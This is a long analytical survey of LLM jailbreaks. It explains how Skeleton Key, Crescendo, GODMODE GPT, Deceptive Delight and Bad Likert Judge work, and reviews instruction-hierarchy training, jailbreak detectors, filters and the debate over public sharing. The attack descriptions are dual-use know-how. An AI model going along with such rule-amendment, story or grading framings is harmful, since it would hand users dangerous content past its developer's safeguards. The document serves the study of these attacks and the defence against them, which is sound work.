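
Skeleton Key is universal in a more literal sense than Crescendo, because its user writes the set-up once and can then ask for anything by name. In Piet and colleagues' terms, the exploit is a fixed text and only the payload changes. Crescendo requires a new conversation for each goal, in which the user avoids naming that goal.

Skeleton Key is also easier to spot. Few ordinary users ask a chat model to change its safety rules, and the harmful request that follows is in plain words, so a filter has two chances to catch the attack before the model writes anything harmful.

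### Seven models and no success rates

Microsoft tested the technique in April and May 2024 and reported that it worked on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R+. The requests covered explosives, biological weapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft said all seven models complied fully and added only the warning.

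The post omits the number of attempts, the success rates, the number of requests Microsoft tried in each category, and who judged the answers. A model that complied every time and one that complied on the tenth try would look the same in such a list.

The list is still good evidence that six companies' models shared a weakness in the spring of 2024. It cannot show which model was most vulnerable, or whether Skeleton Key worked better than the older role-play prompts. Microsoft wrote that the answers seemed completely unfiltered and revealed the extent of each model's knowledge, but it published no assessment of their accuracy or detail. It is therefore uncertain whether the technique would meet Anthropic's 2025 definition of a universal jailbreak.

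### The exception

GPT-4 resisted the request to amend the rules when it came in an ordinary user message, but complied when the same kind of request was in the system message. Most products built on GPT-4 do not let users write the system message, but anyone who uses the model through its API can.

Microsoft concluded that GPT-4 was harder to attack because it separated the system message from the user's request. The attack worked when the request was moved into the system message, which supports that conclusion. But GPT-4o also received the two separately, and the attack worked on it from a user message. Models must therefore also be trained to give system and user messages different weight.

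As the exception shows, this protection stops a user from rewriting the operator's rules, but not a person who rents the model through the API, because that person is the operator. One attack in *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's assessment of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, likewise requires access to the system message as well as the user prompt.

### How a model learns to rank instructions

In April 2024, OpenAI had published a method for teaching models to distinguish system instructions from user instructions. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that jailbreaks and similar attacks succeed largely because models often give text from untrusted sources the same priority as the operator's instructions. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with full control of the machine. They proposed ranking the system message first, then the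 user's messages, then text from outside sources such as web pages.

A model that ignored everything below the top level would be useless, so the training has to teach it when a lower instruction is acceptable. If the system message sets up a car-sales assistant, a user may ask it to speak Spanish but may not turn it into a gardening helper. Wallace and colleagues generated two kinds of training example:

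- **For compatible instructions**, they took a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, split it into parts and placed the parts at different levels. The model learned to give the same answer as it would to the whole request.
- **For conflicting instructions**, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. Where that left nothing sensible to say, it learned to refuse.

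They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version that had the same training without them. The new model did better on every main test. The largest gain, 63%, was in protecting the system message from users who tried to extract it. On kinds of attack that they had deliberately left out of the training, the gains reached 34%. The two models had about the same general ability.

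Jailbreaks were one of the kinds of attack left out of training, and resistance to them improved by more than 30%. However, according to an appendix, the researchers put the jailbreaks in the system message, which has the highest rank, so a model that simply obeyed the ranking would have followed them. The training may instead have taught the model to distrust text that looks like an attempt to override rules, wherever it appears. The side effects fit this interpretation, since the new model more often refused harmless requests wrapped in text that resembled a jailbreak and became worse at answering innocent questions about its system message.

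The ranking of system instructions above user instructions applies more directly to some jailbreaks than others. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks often don't conflict with any earlier instruction, because they target behaviour the model learned in training. The bookshop's customer is trying to override an instruction in the system message, so the model can use the ranking to reject the request. But a Skeleton Key user who asks about explosives may be talking to a product whose system message never mentions them. In that case, the model must also have learned to rank its developer's safety rules above the user's instructions, as OpenAI's Model Spec now requires.

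The experiments in "The Instruction Hierarchy" used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so they do not explain why GPT-4 resisted Skeleton Key. Wallace and colleagues also expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### Recognising a conflict

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a set of training tasks, which it announced in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026). By then its ranking had four levels: system, developer, user and tool, with "developer" meaning the company that builds a product on the model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the correct behaviour as a procedure. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go down the levels in order. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level *i*, then:

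**Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that set contains at least one response; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁**

The model follows a lower-priority instruction if some response would satisfy both it and every instruction above it, and otherwise ignores it. The bookshop has instructed the model not to reveal endings. The model can obey that instruction in Spanish, so a customer who asks for an answer in Spanish can have one. If the customer asks for an ending under a spoiler warning, the model should ignore that request because any response that satisfied it would reveal the ending.

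Skeleton Key is deceptive because the user presents the whole amendment as a request for warnings, which almost any safety rule would allow. But the amendment also requires the model to give an answer that the existing rules prohibit. A model that ranks system instructions above user instructions can still fail if it does not detect this conflict.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN or always including a certain word, because a short program can check whether the model followed them. A second model, with no safety training, tried to make GPT-5-Mini break each rule and revised its attack based on the result of each attempt. The researchers again reserved jailbreaks for testing, because a program cannot reliably judge whether a jailbreak succeeded.

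| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe behaviour in safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

In the safety tests, the trained model had a written safety policy in its system message, so the tests measured how well it enforced a rule it had been given. The human attackers were 127 remote workers who could earn bounties and revise their attempts. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33 against the original. When a second copy of the model also checked the answers, the attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

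One attack that Guo and colleagues excluded from training used a forged system message to give the attacker authority. Like Skeleton Key, it was meant to let a user set the rules, and the trained model resisted it significantly better than the original did. But when the researchers trained an attacking model specifically against the finished version, the attacking model's success rate climbed steadily.

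Over-refusal was again a risk, so the training included harmless requests that an attacking model had rewritten to look forbidden, and penalized refusals of them. Without those requests, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in the safety tests fell from 77% to 61%.

### How well the ranking holds in other models

The leading commercial models of 2026 usually respect the ranking. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) gives each model twelve scores out of 100 for how well it handles conflicting instructions:

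| Model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.3 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium setting | 89.1 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, low setting | 82.6 | 99.8 |

Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than its predecessor, so newer models do not necessarily rank system instructions above user instructions more reliably. GPT-5.4's lowest score depended on how the tester configured it.

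Freely downloadable models are less consistent. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between the system message and the user. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and others treated the two alike. In the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but it still represented the conflict internally, and its internal activity predicted which side it would follow. In a trial with four conflicts, altering that activity raised the rate at which it followed the system message from 13% to 53%.

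These conflicts concerned formatting, word choice and style. A model that keeps to an operator's preferred format might still let a user amend a safety rule, and the reverse is also possible. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model gives more influence to anything marked as privileged, so all such training also assumes that text is labeled correctly.

### What Microsoft changed and recommended

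Microsoft told the affected companies about Skeleton Key before it published. It did not say how far in advance, but its tests began in April, so the companies had less than three months' notice. Microsoft also announced two changes to its own services.

The first was on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, where the company used Prompt Shields, a classifier that screens inputs for jailbreak attempts, to detect and block the attack. Prompt Shields was on by default for the models Microsoft hosted as a service in its Azure catalogue, and customers could choose how strict it should be. Microsoft recommended the strictest setting and gave no figure for how many harmless prompts that setting would block.

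Microsoft also published no success rates from before and after the change. Prompt Shields would be a mechanism-level fix if it detected any attempt to amend a model's safety rules, and a text-level fix if it detected only wording close to Microsoft's example. Outsiders cannot tell which it was without a test on reworded versions. Mindgard, a security company, reported in 2024 that attackers could evade Prompt Shields or greatly reduce its accuracy. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) says that the company told Microsoft about the problem on 6 June, nearly three weeks before the Skeleton Key post recommended the product. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected in Microsoft's Azure AI system filters* (2024), Microsoft acknowledged the findings that month and had reduced the problem by October through fixes or better detection. The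 article gives Mindgard's account of the reply and does not quote Microsoft.

The second change was a software update to the models behind Microsoft's other AI products, including the Copilot assistants. As with Crescendo, the company did not say what the update contained.

Neither change could affect the same models outside Microsoft's services, whether people ran Llama 3 themselves or used the other companies' own products.

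Microsoft advised customers who build their own products to combine four safeguards:

- **Input filtering**, to block the request to amend the rules before the model reads it.
- **A stronger system message**, which tells the model how to behave and to resist attempts to undermine its safety instructions.
- **Output filtering**, to catch a harmful answer if the model accepts the amendment.
- **Abuse monitoring**, in which a separate AI system, similar to the AI Watchdog of April 2024, looks for repeated misuse.

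The advice about system messages is the easiest to check against later evidence. Wallace and colleagues found that writing the ranking of instructions into the system message worked far less well than training the model to follow it, though doing both sometimes worked best. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the operator's instructions after the user's text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. On the version they had trained, the safeguards they tried improved robustness less and reduced capability more, and some reduced both. A stronger system message is therefore most useful to a customer whose model has not learned the ranking well, though such a model is also the least likely to follow the message.

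Output filtering is better suited to stopping Skeleton Key than Crescendo, because the answer Skeleton Key produces is openly harmful. Microsoft's tests also included subjects such as explosives, which a filter can recognise more easily than misinformation. Abuse monitoring cannot stop a first attempt, but a user who asks about one forbidden subject after another leaves an obvious record.

### No public response from the other companies

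Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere do not appear to have commented publicly on Skeleton Key. ITPro's news report on the disclosure, *Microsoft warns 'Skeleton Key' can crack popular AI models for dangerous outputs*, includes no reply from any of them. They may still have changed their models or filters without announcing it.

Such silence was not unusual. In March 2025 CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, notified AI companies of two other jailbreaks. Its record, last updated in late April, contains no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta or Mistral.

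### Later tests

TechRadar's *AI models could be hacked by a whole new type of Skeleton Key attacks* describes the earliest retest, an informal trial soon after the disclosure. Google's Gemini complied, while ChatGPT refused, citing guidelines against helping people make dangerous or illegal items. The trial suggests that at least one product was still vulnerable after the technique became public, but one exchange with each chatbot is not enough to estimate a success rate.

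The only published figures for a newer model seem to come from *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026). To demonstrate an automated testing tool from their company, Dreadnode, the researchers attacked Meta's Llama 4 Scout with 68 goals involving harmful or biased content. Attacks that used the tool's "skeleton-key framing" succeeded 100% of the time.

That figure is a poor measure of Skeleton Key itself. The attacks combined its framing with an automated method that rewrote prompts or built up a conversation, and those methods succeeded 80% of the time with no special framing. The definition of success was also loose. The overall rate of 85% counts 573 of 674 attacks as successes, but Dheekonda and colleagues classify only 401 of them as full jailbreaks and 20 as partial ones. The other 152 were apparently refusals that still received a low severity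 score. The model that wrote the attacks also judged the results.

A larger study from October 2026, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), does not settle the matter either. It tested twelve known techniques on eight freely downloadable models but excluded multi-turn attacks, and Skeleton Key as Microsoft described it takes more than one message. A single-message adaptation could be among the twelve, but readers cannot tell because the researchers kept the list secret, partly so that developers could not tune their models to it.

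It is therefore unknown how often Skeleton Key works on current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, in its published wording or a new one. Judging by their scores on tests of ranking instructions, these models probably resist a user's attempt to amend their guidelines better than most models did in 2024, but those tests did not use Skeleton Key. Testing it would not be hard, because Microsoft includes it as a ready-made two-step test in PyRIT, its free testing toolkit, but none of the companies whose models Microsoft named appears to have published a result.

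## Universal prompts shared in public

Microsoft warned the affected companies about Crescendo and Skeleton Key before it published either. Hobbyists often post working jailbreaks with no such delay, and the best known of them in 2024 was Pliny the Prompter. OpenAI launched GPT-4o at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 pm, according to a VentureBeat interview with Pliny (2024), Pliny posted a prompt on X that anyone could paste into ChatGPT to get past the new model's restrictions.

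### How prompts spread

Alex Albert ran JailbreakChat, an earlier website for sharing such prompts, from early 2023 to 2024. Visitors uploaded prompts, the site published them after brief vetting, and registered users voted on whether they worked. The most popular prompts appeared at the top, each with a gap where the user could insert any request. Fortune (2023) reported that Albert had used jailbreaks to get directions for building weapons, but also for harmless requests such as imitations of Ernest Hemingway, which ChatGPT would have written without a jailbreak.

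According to VentureBeat, Pliny started a Discord server in May 2023. At first, its members were a handful of friends who challenged one another to extract the hidden instructions of customised chatbots. The server had 40,000 members by the time Pliny and a collaborator, John V, appeared on Latent Space's later podcast *Jailbreaking AGI*. Pliny also keeps prompt templates in a public repository. A new prompt can therefore reach thousands of people, including staff at the company whose model it jailbreaks, on the day someone writes it.

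The podcast's guests separate "hard" jailbreaks, which are single prompts that anyone can copy, from "soft" ones, which unfold over a conversation. Hard jailbreaks are much easier to share. The guests say hackers were using conversations like Crescendo's years before academics described them, which is plausible because Crescendo requires no special equipment.

### What the prompts combine

A typical shared prompt combines several techniques in one message. One is a fixed answer format, which tells the model how to lay out its reply. Another is a persona, usually a character with no restrictions, as in the older "Do Anything Now" prompts. Both exploit the model's competing objectives of following instructions and refusing harmful requests, because a refusal would disobey an instruction that looks harmless.

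Altered spelling, such as numbers in place of letters, exploits mismatched generalization and can also hide harmful words from an output classifier. Many prompts add strings of apparently meaningless symbols. According to Latent Space, Pliny aims to use controlled chaos to push a model away from the kinds of text it was trained on, which is close to Wei and colleagues' explanation.

Wei and colleagues found that combined attacks worked best, but nobody seems to have measured what each element of Pliny's prompts adds. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) points out that Pliny may simply like the altered spelling and have broken the safeguards some other way.

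Public prompts can also end up in later models' training data. According to Latent Space, AI models have learned a decorative divider that Pliny uses so well that it turns up unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If so, a model might learn to associate the divider with jailbreaks and refuse, or it might learn from the posted examples to comply.

### GODMODE GPT

On 29 May 2024, sixteen days after the GPT-4o launch, Pliny released a custom GPT called GODMODE GPT. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with standing instructions and shares with other users. Pliny had put a jailbreak in those instructions, so users did not have to paste one in themselves.

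The bookshop's assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose the shop lets customers make their own versions of the assistant, and one customer builds a version that treats every question as part of a school quiz. Other customers can then ask that version for the ending of any novel without knowing the trick.

Pliny's instructions may also have been more effective because they were built in rather than sent in an ordinary message. Skeleton Key worked on GPT-4 only from the system message, but it is unknown whether placement made a similar difference for Pliny's instructions on GPT-4o.

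Pliny's screenshots showed the chatbot giving instructions for making methamphetamine and napalm, but they are the only evidence of those two successes. The evidence that the jailbreak worked in general is better, because journalists at Futurism tried it themselves. BGR reports that they succeeded in getting help with making an illegal drug and hot-wiring a car. Neither the screenshots nor the trial shows that the instructions were correct, which matters if the concern is a user who cannot tell whether they are.

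OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT from ChatGPT within hours, after it had spread on X and Futurism had written about it. The company told Futurism it was aware of the GPT and had "taken action due to a violation of our policies," but did not answer a question about whether altered spelling could get around its safeguards.

That statement covers the removal of the GPT but mentions no change to GPT-4o. BGR's writer was certain that OpenAI had also taken steps to stop people from building similar GPTs, but he was guessing and cited no evidence from the company. Removing the GPT took away the easiest way to use the jailbreak, but that alone would not have stopped someone who had the instructions from putting them into another custom GPT.

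There is slightly more evidence that OpenAI made a change in response to the earlier prompt, from 13 May. VentureBeat wrote that the prompt worked until OpenAI patched it, but did not give a date or say whether OpenAI had changed the model or a filter. In the same article, Pliny said that none of the jailbreaks had ever been "fully patched" and that retrying a few times or changing a couple of words was enough to make one work again.

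Both accounts could be true. OpenAI may have blocked the published text, or made it work less often, without blocking reworded versions, as it apparently did with the 2023 prompts. Pliny also gave no success rates, and a jailbreak that rarely works can seem reliable after enough retries. A patch could therefore have greatly reduced a prompt's success rate and still have looked like a failure to Pliny.

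### Warnings, contracts and later releases

OpenAI can ban users who break its rules, but Pliny said in the 2024 interview that AI companies had sent warnings and never a ban. Some companies or their partners had contacted Pliny and were "quite impressed". Pliny believed most of them saw public jailbreaking as a service to them. At the time, Pliny was earning money from contract work that included some red teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). The interview does not name the clients.

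Latent Space reports that Pliny sat out a challenge in which Anthropic offered a $30,000 bounty for jailbreaks. Pliny complained of faults in the interface, errors by the judge and changes to the goal, but the larger objection was that Anthropic would not make the resulting data public. Pliny and John V also help lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers that will not take on a project if it cannot publish the data.

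Pliny was still announcing jailbreaks in 2026. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 that June with extra safeguards, and Pliny soon claimed to have bypassed them and extracted the model's system message. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic denied the posted examples showed a real jailbreak of its core safety systems. Pliny's claim rests on those examples, so it is much weaker evidence than Futurism's trial of GODMODE GPT. The two sides may have meant different things by a jailbreak, since a model can answer a question it would normally refuse without giving the dangerous help that the strictest safeguards are meant to prevent.

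The US government soon restricted access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak other than Pliny's. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide a way to exploit one.

A company can delete a custom GPT or update a filter on its own service, but it cannot delete or update copies of a model that people have already downloaded, such as the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. A public prompt that works on such a model will keep working on every unmodified copy.

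### Detectors that learn from new prompts

Developers can read public posts too, and add each new prompt to their filters' training data. Keeping up is difficult because people would have to label a constant stream of prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could do most of this labelling itself.

The researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023, and used them to train a small language model as an input classifier. People labelled only the first month's prompts. Each week after that, the classifier labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it on all the prompts to date, treating its labels as correct. They compared it with a classifier they never retrained and one they retrained weekly with correct human labels.

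The next table shows the share of jailbreaks that each detector missed when the researchers allowed three false alarms per thousand harmless prompts.

| Detector | Trained first on one week | Trained first on one month |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.2% |

When the detector started with a month of human labels, its own labels were as useful as people's. When it started with only a week of them, it made more mistakes and then trained on those mistakes. When the researchers also cut retraining to once every two months, it did no better than the detector they never retrained. The method therefore needs enough human labels at the start and frequent retraining. PromptGuard, a free, ready-made filter from Meta, did much worse than any of these detectors. At ten false alarms per thousand,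 it missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% for the self-trained detector.

The way the researchers built the collection probably made detection easier. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks come from 76 distinct prompts on JailbreakChat. The researchers had no record of how often people used each prompt, so they estimated it from the votes. They assumed that novices choose the most popular prompts and experienced users choose those rising fastest. They drew ten prompts a day accordingly and attached a different harmful request to each, so the same wording reached the detector repeatedly. Real users also reuse popular prompts, but jailbreaks would be harder to track if a community rewrote its prompts every day.

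Piet and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of attack, both produced by computer search, that were unlike any in the collection. Among the prompts that drew a harmful answer from a test model, the detector caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

For such cases they built a second system, *active monitoring*, which applies their definition of a universal jailbreak directly:

1. It picks out prompts that have already drawn a harmful answer.
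2. A language model separates the possible exploit from the harmful request.
3. The system joins the exploit to ten other requests, each involving a different type of harm, and sends them to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system labels the exploit a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same two kinds of successful attack. On the main collection, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, with ten false alarms per thousand harmless prompts. It cannot prevent the first harmful answer, because it starts only after one has been produced. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could then add the new jailbreak to the detector's training examples. Both systems handle single prompts only, so neither was tested on a Crescendo conversation.

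### Blocking a family after one example

Piet and colleagues' detector learned from prompts that arrived over many months. In their Rapid Response study of November 2024, Peng and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, examined how much a developer could do with a single example of a jailbreak. They argued that developers should plan to detect and block new jailbreaks quickly, because attackers had broken even the best fixed defences within hours of their release.

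Researchers used six families of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Skeleton Key, against GPT-4o and two smaller models. Meta's Llama Guard 2, an input classifier, screened the prompts sent to each model. The researchers took one successful attack from each family and had another language model write imitations aimed at other harmful requests. It made 1,000 attempts per family. The researchers then used the imitations, along with ordinary prompts, to update the defence.

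The first test of each defence used new attacks from the same families, and the second used altered versions of those attacks, such as many-shot prompts with more examples or Crescendo conversations in code. The second test is closer to what a developer faces after publication, when people begin to modify a prompt that has stopped working.

The researchers compared five ways of using the imitations:

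- retraining the input classifier on them;
- writing text patterns that match them;
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts;
- showing the input classifier the most similar examples each time it checks a prompt;
- adding protective text to the end of the user's prompt.

Retraining the input classifier worked best. Averaged over the models, it cut the attack success rate, as judged by a Llama 3 model, by a factor of more than 240 on the same attack families and more than 15 on the altered versions.

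The results for the text patterns show why a developer needs both tests. After one example per family, the patterns reduced attack success on the same families more than 15-fold, but they did much worse on the altered versions, so they behaved like a text-level fix. The retrained classifier came closer to a mechanism-level fix, although the altered attacks still belonged to families it had seen.

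Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Over both tests combined, 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers retrained the classifier on the original examples alone, and about 1.3% when they added the full set of imitations. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped too, but less consistently.

Retraining caused only a small increase in refusals of harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the increase was small partly because the ordinary prompts used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic. They also warn that attackers who knew how the system worked might design attacks to get around it.

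Rapid response is useful only if the developer learns of a jailbreak before it does much damage. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise harmful answers only after sending them. They therefore consider rapid response most suitable where each failure does little harm, or where a criminal would need the model's help over a long period. It is inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause a disaster.

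### The argument over open sharing

Pliny defends publishing partly because it gives companies free testing. People will look for weaknesses whether or not a company invites them, and a public post lets the company fix a flaw that someone else might have kept secret. Peng and colleagues' results give this some support if well-meaning people tend to discover the same attacks as malicious ones, because one example of a new attack can be enough to block many others. Public posts also help outside researchers. Almost all the jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' collection came from public websites and forums, and without them the study would have needed private data from an AI company.

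Publicity can also push a company to act. OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours of its release. But publicity does not always lead to a quick fix to the model, and public prompts kept working on GPT-3.5 for months in 2023. A fix may also block only the exact text of a prompt, as Timm and colleagues expect for widely shared prompts.

Pliny also argues that the safeguards achieve little and block harmless uses such as songs and medical or financial analysis. Latent Space adds that open-source models are close behind the restricted ones, so locking down a commercial chatbot does not keep dangerous abilities out of reach. This is persuasive for information that is easy to find anyway. BGR observed that a search engine could probably have supplied what GODMODE GPT did, only more slowly. It is less persuasive for the most capable models, because jailbreaking them would release abilities that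 freely available models lack.

The main objection to sharing a working prompt is that it gives unskilled people an ability they would not otherwise have. They can paste a jailbreak in seconds without the practice needed to discover one, and GODMODE GPT removed the need to paste anything. A later fix also cannot remove answers that people have already saved. No study has measured how much harm public prompts have caused, so the size of the risk is uncertain, but it grows as models become more capable.

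Private reporting gives developers much of the same benefit. After reviewing the Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5, Anthropic built a classifier that it said blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic then opened a programme for other researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5, Poireault reports. But private reporting does not give outsiders data for their own research, and the public must rely on the company's account of the fix.

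Coordinated disclosure, which Microsoft's researchers used for Crescendo, meets most of these objections. Pliny gave OpenAI almost no time to prepare before publishing the GPT-4o prompt. Publishing it a few months later would have given researchers nearly as much to study, with less risk to the public in the meantime. The delay would help only if OpenAI used it to fix the weakness, and the prospect of publication would give the company a reason to do so.

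## Deceptive Delight, Bad Likert Judge and other disclosures by security firms

Security companies publish jailbreaks too, usually under a brand name and with advice for customers. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 described two multi-turn attacks in 2024, Deceptive Delight in October and Bad Likert Judge in December. Unit 42 published success rates, which Microsoft had left out of its post on Skeleton Key. But it did not name the models it tested, so outsiders cannot check whether any developer fixed the weaknesses.

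### A harmful topic among cheerful ones

In Unit 42's *Deceptive Delight*, the user first asks the model for a story that connects a harmful topic with harmless ones, such as a wedding or a graduation. The user then asks for more detail on every topic, and the model often includes harmful detail in its answer. The user can also send a third message asking for more about the harmful topic alone.

A customer of the bookshop from the first section might ask the shop's assistant for a cheerful letter about a picnic, a birthday and the last chapter of a novel, and then ask it to expand on all three. The assistant would refuse to answer a direct question about the novel's ending, but it may reveal the ending while expanding the letter.

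Unit 42 attributes Deceptive Delight's success to a model's limited "attention span", comparing it to a person who skims a detailed report and misses a warning, but did not test this explanation. The model is unlikely to be running out of memory, because a few short messages take up very little of a modern context window. Adding harmless topics also did not consistently help the attacker, as it should if distraction were the main cause. The success rate rose from 63.7% with one harmless topic to 68.6% with two, then fell to 60.5% with three, apparently because the answers became less detailed about the harmful topic.

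The story format may matter as much as the distraction. Asking for a coherent story is harmless in itself, but the model cannot fully comply if it refuses one of the topics, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. Unit 42 did not test a story about the harmful topic alone, so its results cannot separate the two effects.

Like Crescendo, Deceptive Delight uses later messages to ask the model to expand on what it has already written. But a Deceptive Delight user names the harmful topic in the first message, where an input filter could detect it, while a Crescendo conversation starts without mentioning the attacker's goal.

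### What the 8,000 attempts measured

Unit 42 wrote 40 harmful topics in six categories, including violence, self-harm and hate. It made five versions of the attack for each topic and ran each version five times on each of eight models, 8,000 attempts in total. That many attempts makes the average more stable, but they covered only 40 topics, and Unit 42 warns that its choice of topics may have biased the differences between categories.

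Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and again for quality, meaning how relevant and detailed it was. An attempt counted as a success if both scores were at least 3. By this measure, 64.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 5.8% when Unit 42 asked about the same harmful topics directly.

Unit 42's test is stricter than Anthropic's for many-shot jailbreaking because it includes a quality score, but an answer with a middling score still falls well short of Anthropic's 2025 standard for a universal jailbreak. When Unit 42 counted only answers with top marks on both scales, the success rate was much lower on every model.

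The third message raised the average harmfulness score by 21% and the quality score by 33%. A fourth did not raise the scores further, and on some models they fell slightly. Unit 42 attributes this to the amount of harmful text already in the conversation, which made the model's safety training more likely to take effect. If so, the training usually took effect only after the model had produced harmful text.

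Unit 42 switched off all content filters for these tests to measure only the models' safety training. The 65% success rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the attack would work on a finished product.

### Turning a grader into a writer

A Likert scale is a rating scale, often used in surveys to measure how strongly people agree with a statement. Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge* describes an attack in which the user asks the model to grade other models' answers for harmfulness, explains what each grade means, and then asks for a sample answer at each grade. If the attack works, the sample with the highest grade contains the harmful material, and the user can ask for more detail in one or two further messages.

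At the bookshop, a customer might ask the assistant to help grade book reviews by how much of the plot they reveal. Once it agrees, the customer asks for a sample review of a particular novel at every grade, and the sample for the top grade reveals the ending.

Unit 42 reasons that a model able to grade harmful content must have learned what such content looks like, and that an indirect request can draw on this knowledge without triggering a refusal. Wei and colleagues' concept of mismatched generalization is compatible with this explanation. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse requests for harmful content but not requests for examples on a grading scale. Unit 42 did not examine the models' training or internal activity, so both explanations are plausible but unproven.

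The technique resembles Skeleton Key in that the user first gets the model to accept a role or rule and then uses it. As in Crescendo, the message that produces the harmful answer can refer to the earlier conversation instead of naming what the user wants.

Developers would find it hard to remove a model's ability to grade answers for harm, because they and many researchers use it as a safety tool. Unit 42 itself used a model to rate harmfulness on a three-point scale. A good fix would have to let a model grade an existing answer but not write a new harmful one.

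### How much the technique added

Unit 42 tested Bad Likert Judge on six models, with 1,440 cases in eight categories. On a set of answers scored by hand, the judge's verdicts matched the human scores 85% of the time.

The post reports an improvement over direct requests of more than 60% in its summary, but of over 75 percentage points in its results section. One of the eight categories tested was an attempt to extract the model's system message, which failed on five of the six models. Without that category, the average success rate works out at about 75% with the technique and 12% with direct requests. That is a gain of about 63 percentage points, which would explain the summary's figure, and the 75 in the results section seems to be the success rate itself.

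Results differed widely between models. Model 6 answered 59.4% of the harmful requests when Unit 42 asked directly, which left much less room for the technique to raise that rate. Model 5 was the most resistant, with an average success rate of 32% across all eight categories, but the technique still succeeded 93% of the time with hateful content, compared with 11% for illegal activities. A model can therefore have a low average even if its training barely works on one subject.

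### What filters changed

Unit 42 then repeated the Bad Likert Judge attacks with every content filter the AI services offered, applied to both prompts and answers at the strongest setting. It reports that the filters reduced the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points.

A drop of 89.2 percentage points is impossible, because the highest average success rate on any model without filters was 87.6%. Unit 42 probably meant a relative reduction of 89.2%, which would leave roughly 8% of attempts succeeding. Filters were still a far better defence than the models' training alone, but someone who could retry the attack a dozen times might well get through.

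Unit 42 acknowledges that filters can block harmless requests, but it did not measure how often this happened. The strongest setting is the most likely to block them, so many companies may choose a weaker one.

There is no equivalent result for Deceptive Delight. Unit 42 recommends content filters against it, but also says the harmless topics are likely to mislead them. Filters are usually smaller and less capable than the models they protect because they have to work quickly. The reduction measured for Bad Likert Judge may therefore not apply to it.

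### What users of finished products could expect

Most people use language models through finished products, which may have their own filters. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* tested 17 such products through their web pages, with data up to 10 November 2024. The researchers entered the prompts and checked the answers by hand. They expected the products to have strong protections beyond the models' own training, but found that all of them were vulnerable to at least some jailbreaks.

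The table shows the share of attempts that produced harmful content, such as hateful text, malware or advice on crime. For three of the techniques, Unit 42 gives a range across kinds of content.

| Technique | ASR (share of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Storytelling, in a single message | 52.1–73.9% |
| Role play, in a single message | 48.5–69.9% |
| Bad Likert Judge | 45.9% |
| Crescendo | 43.2% |
| "Do Anything Now" (DAN) | 7.5–9.2% |

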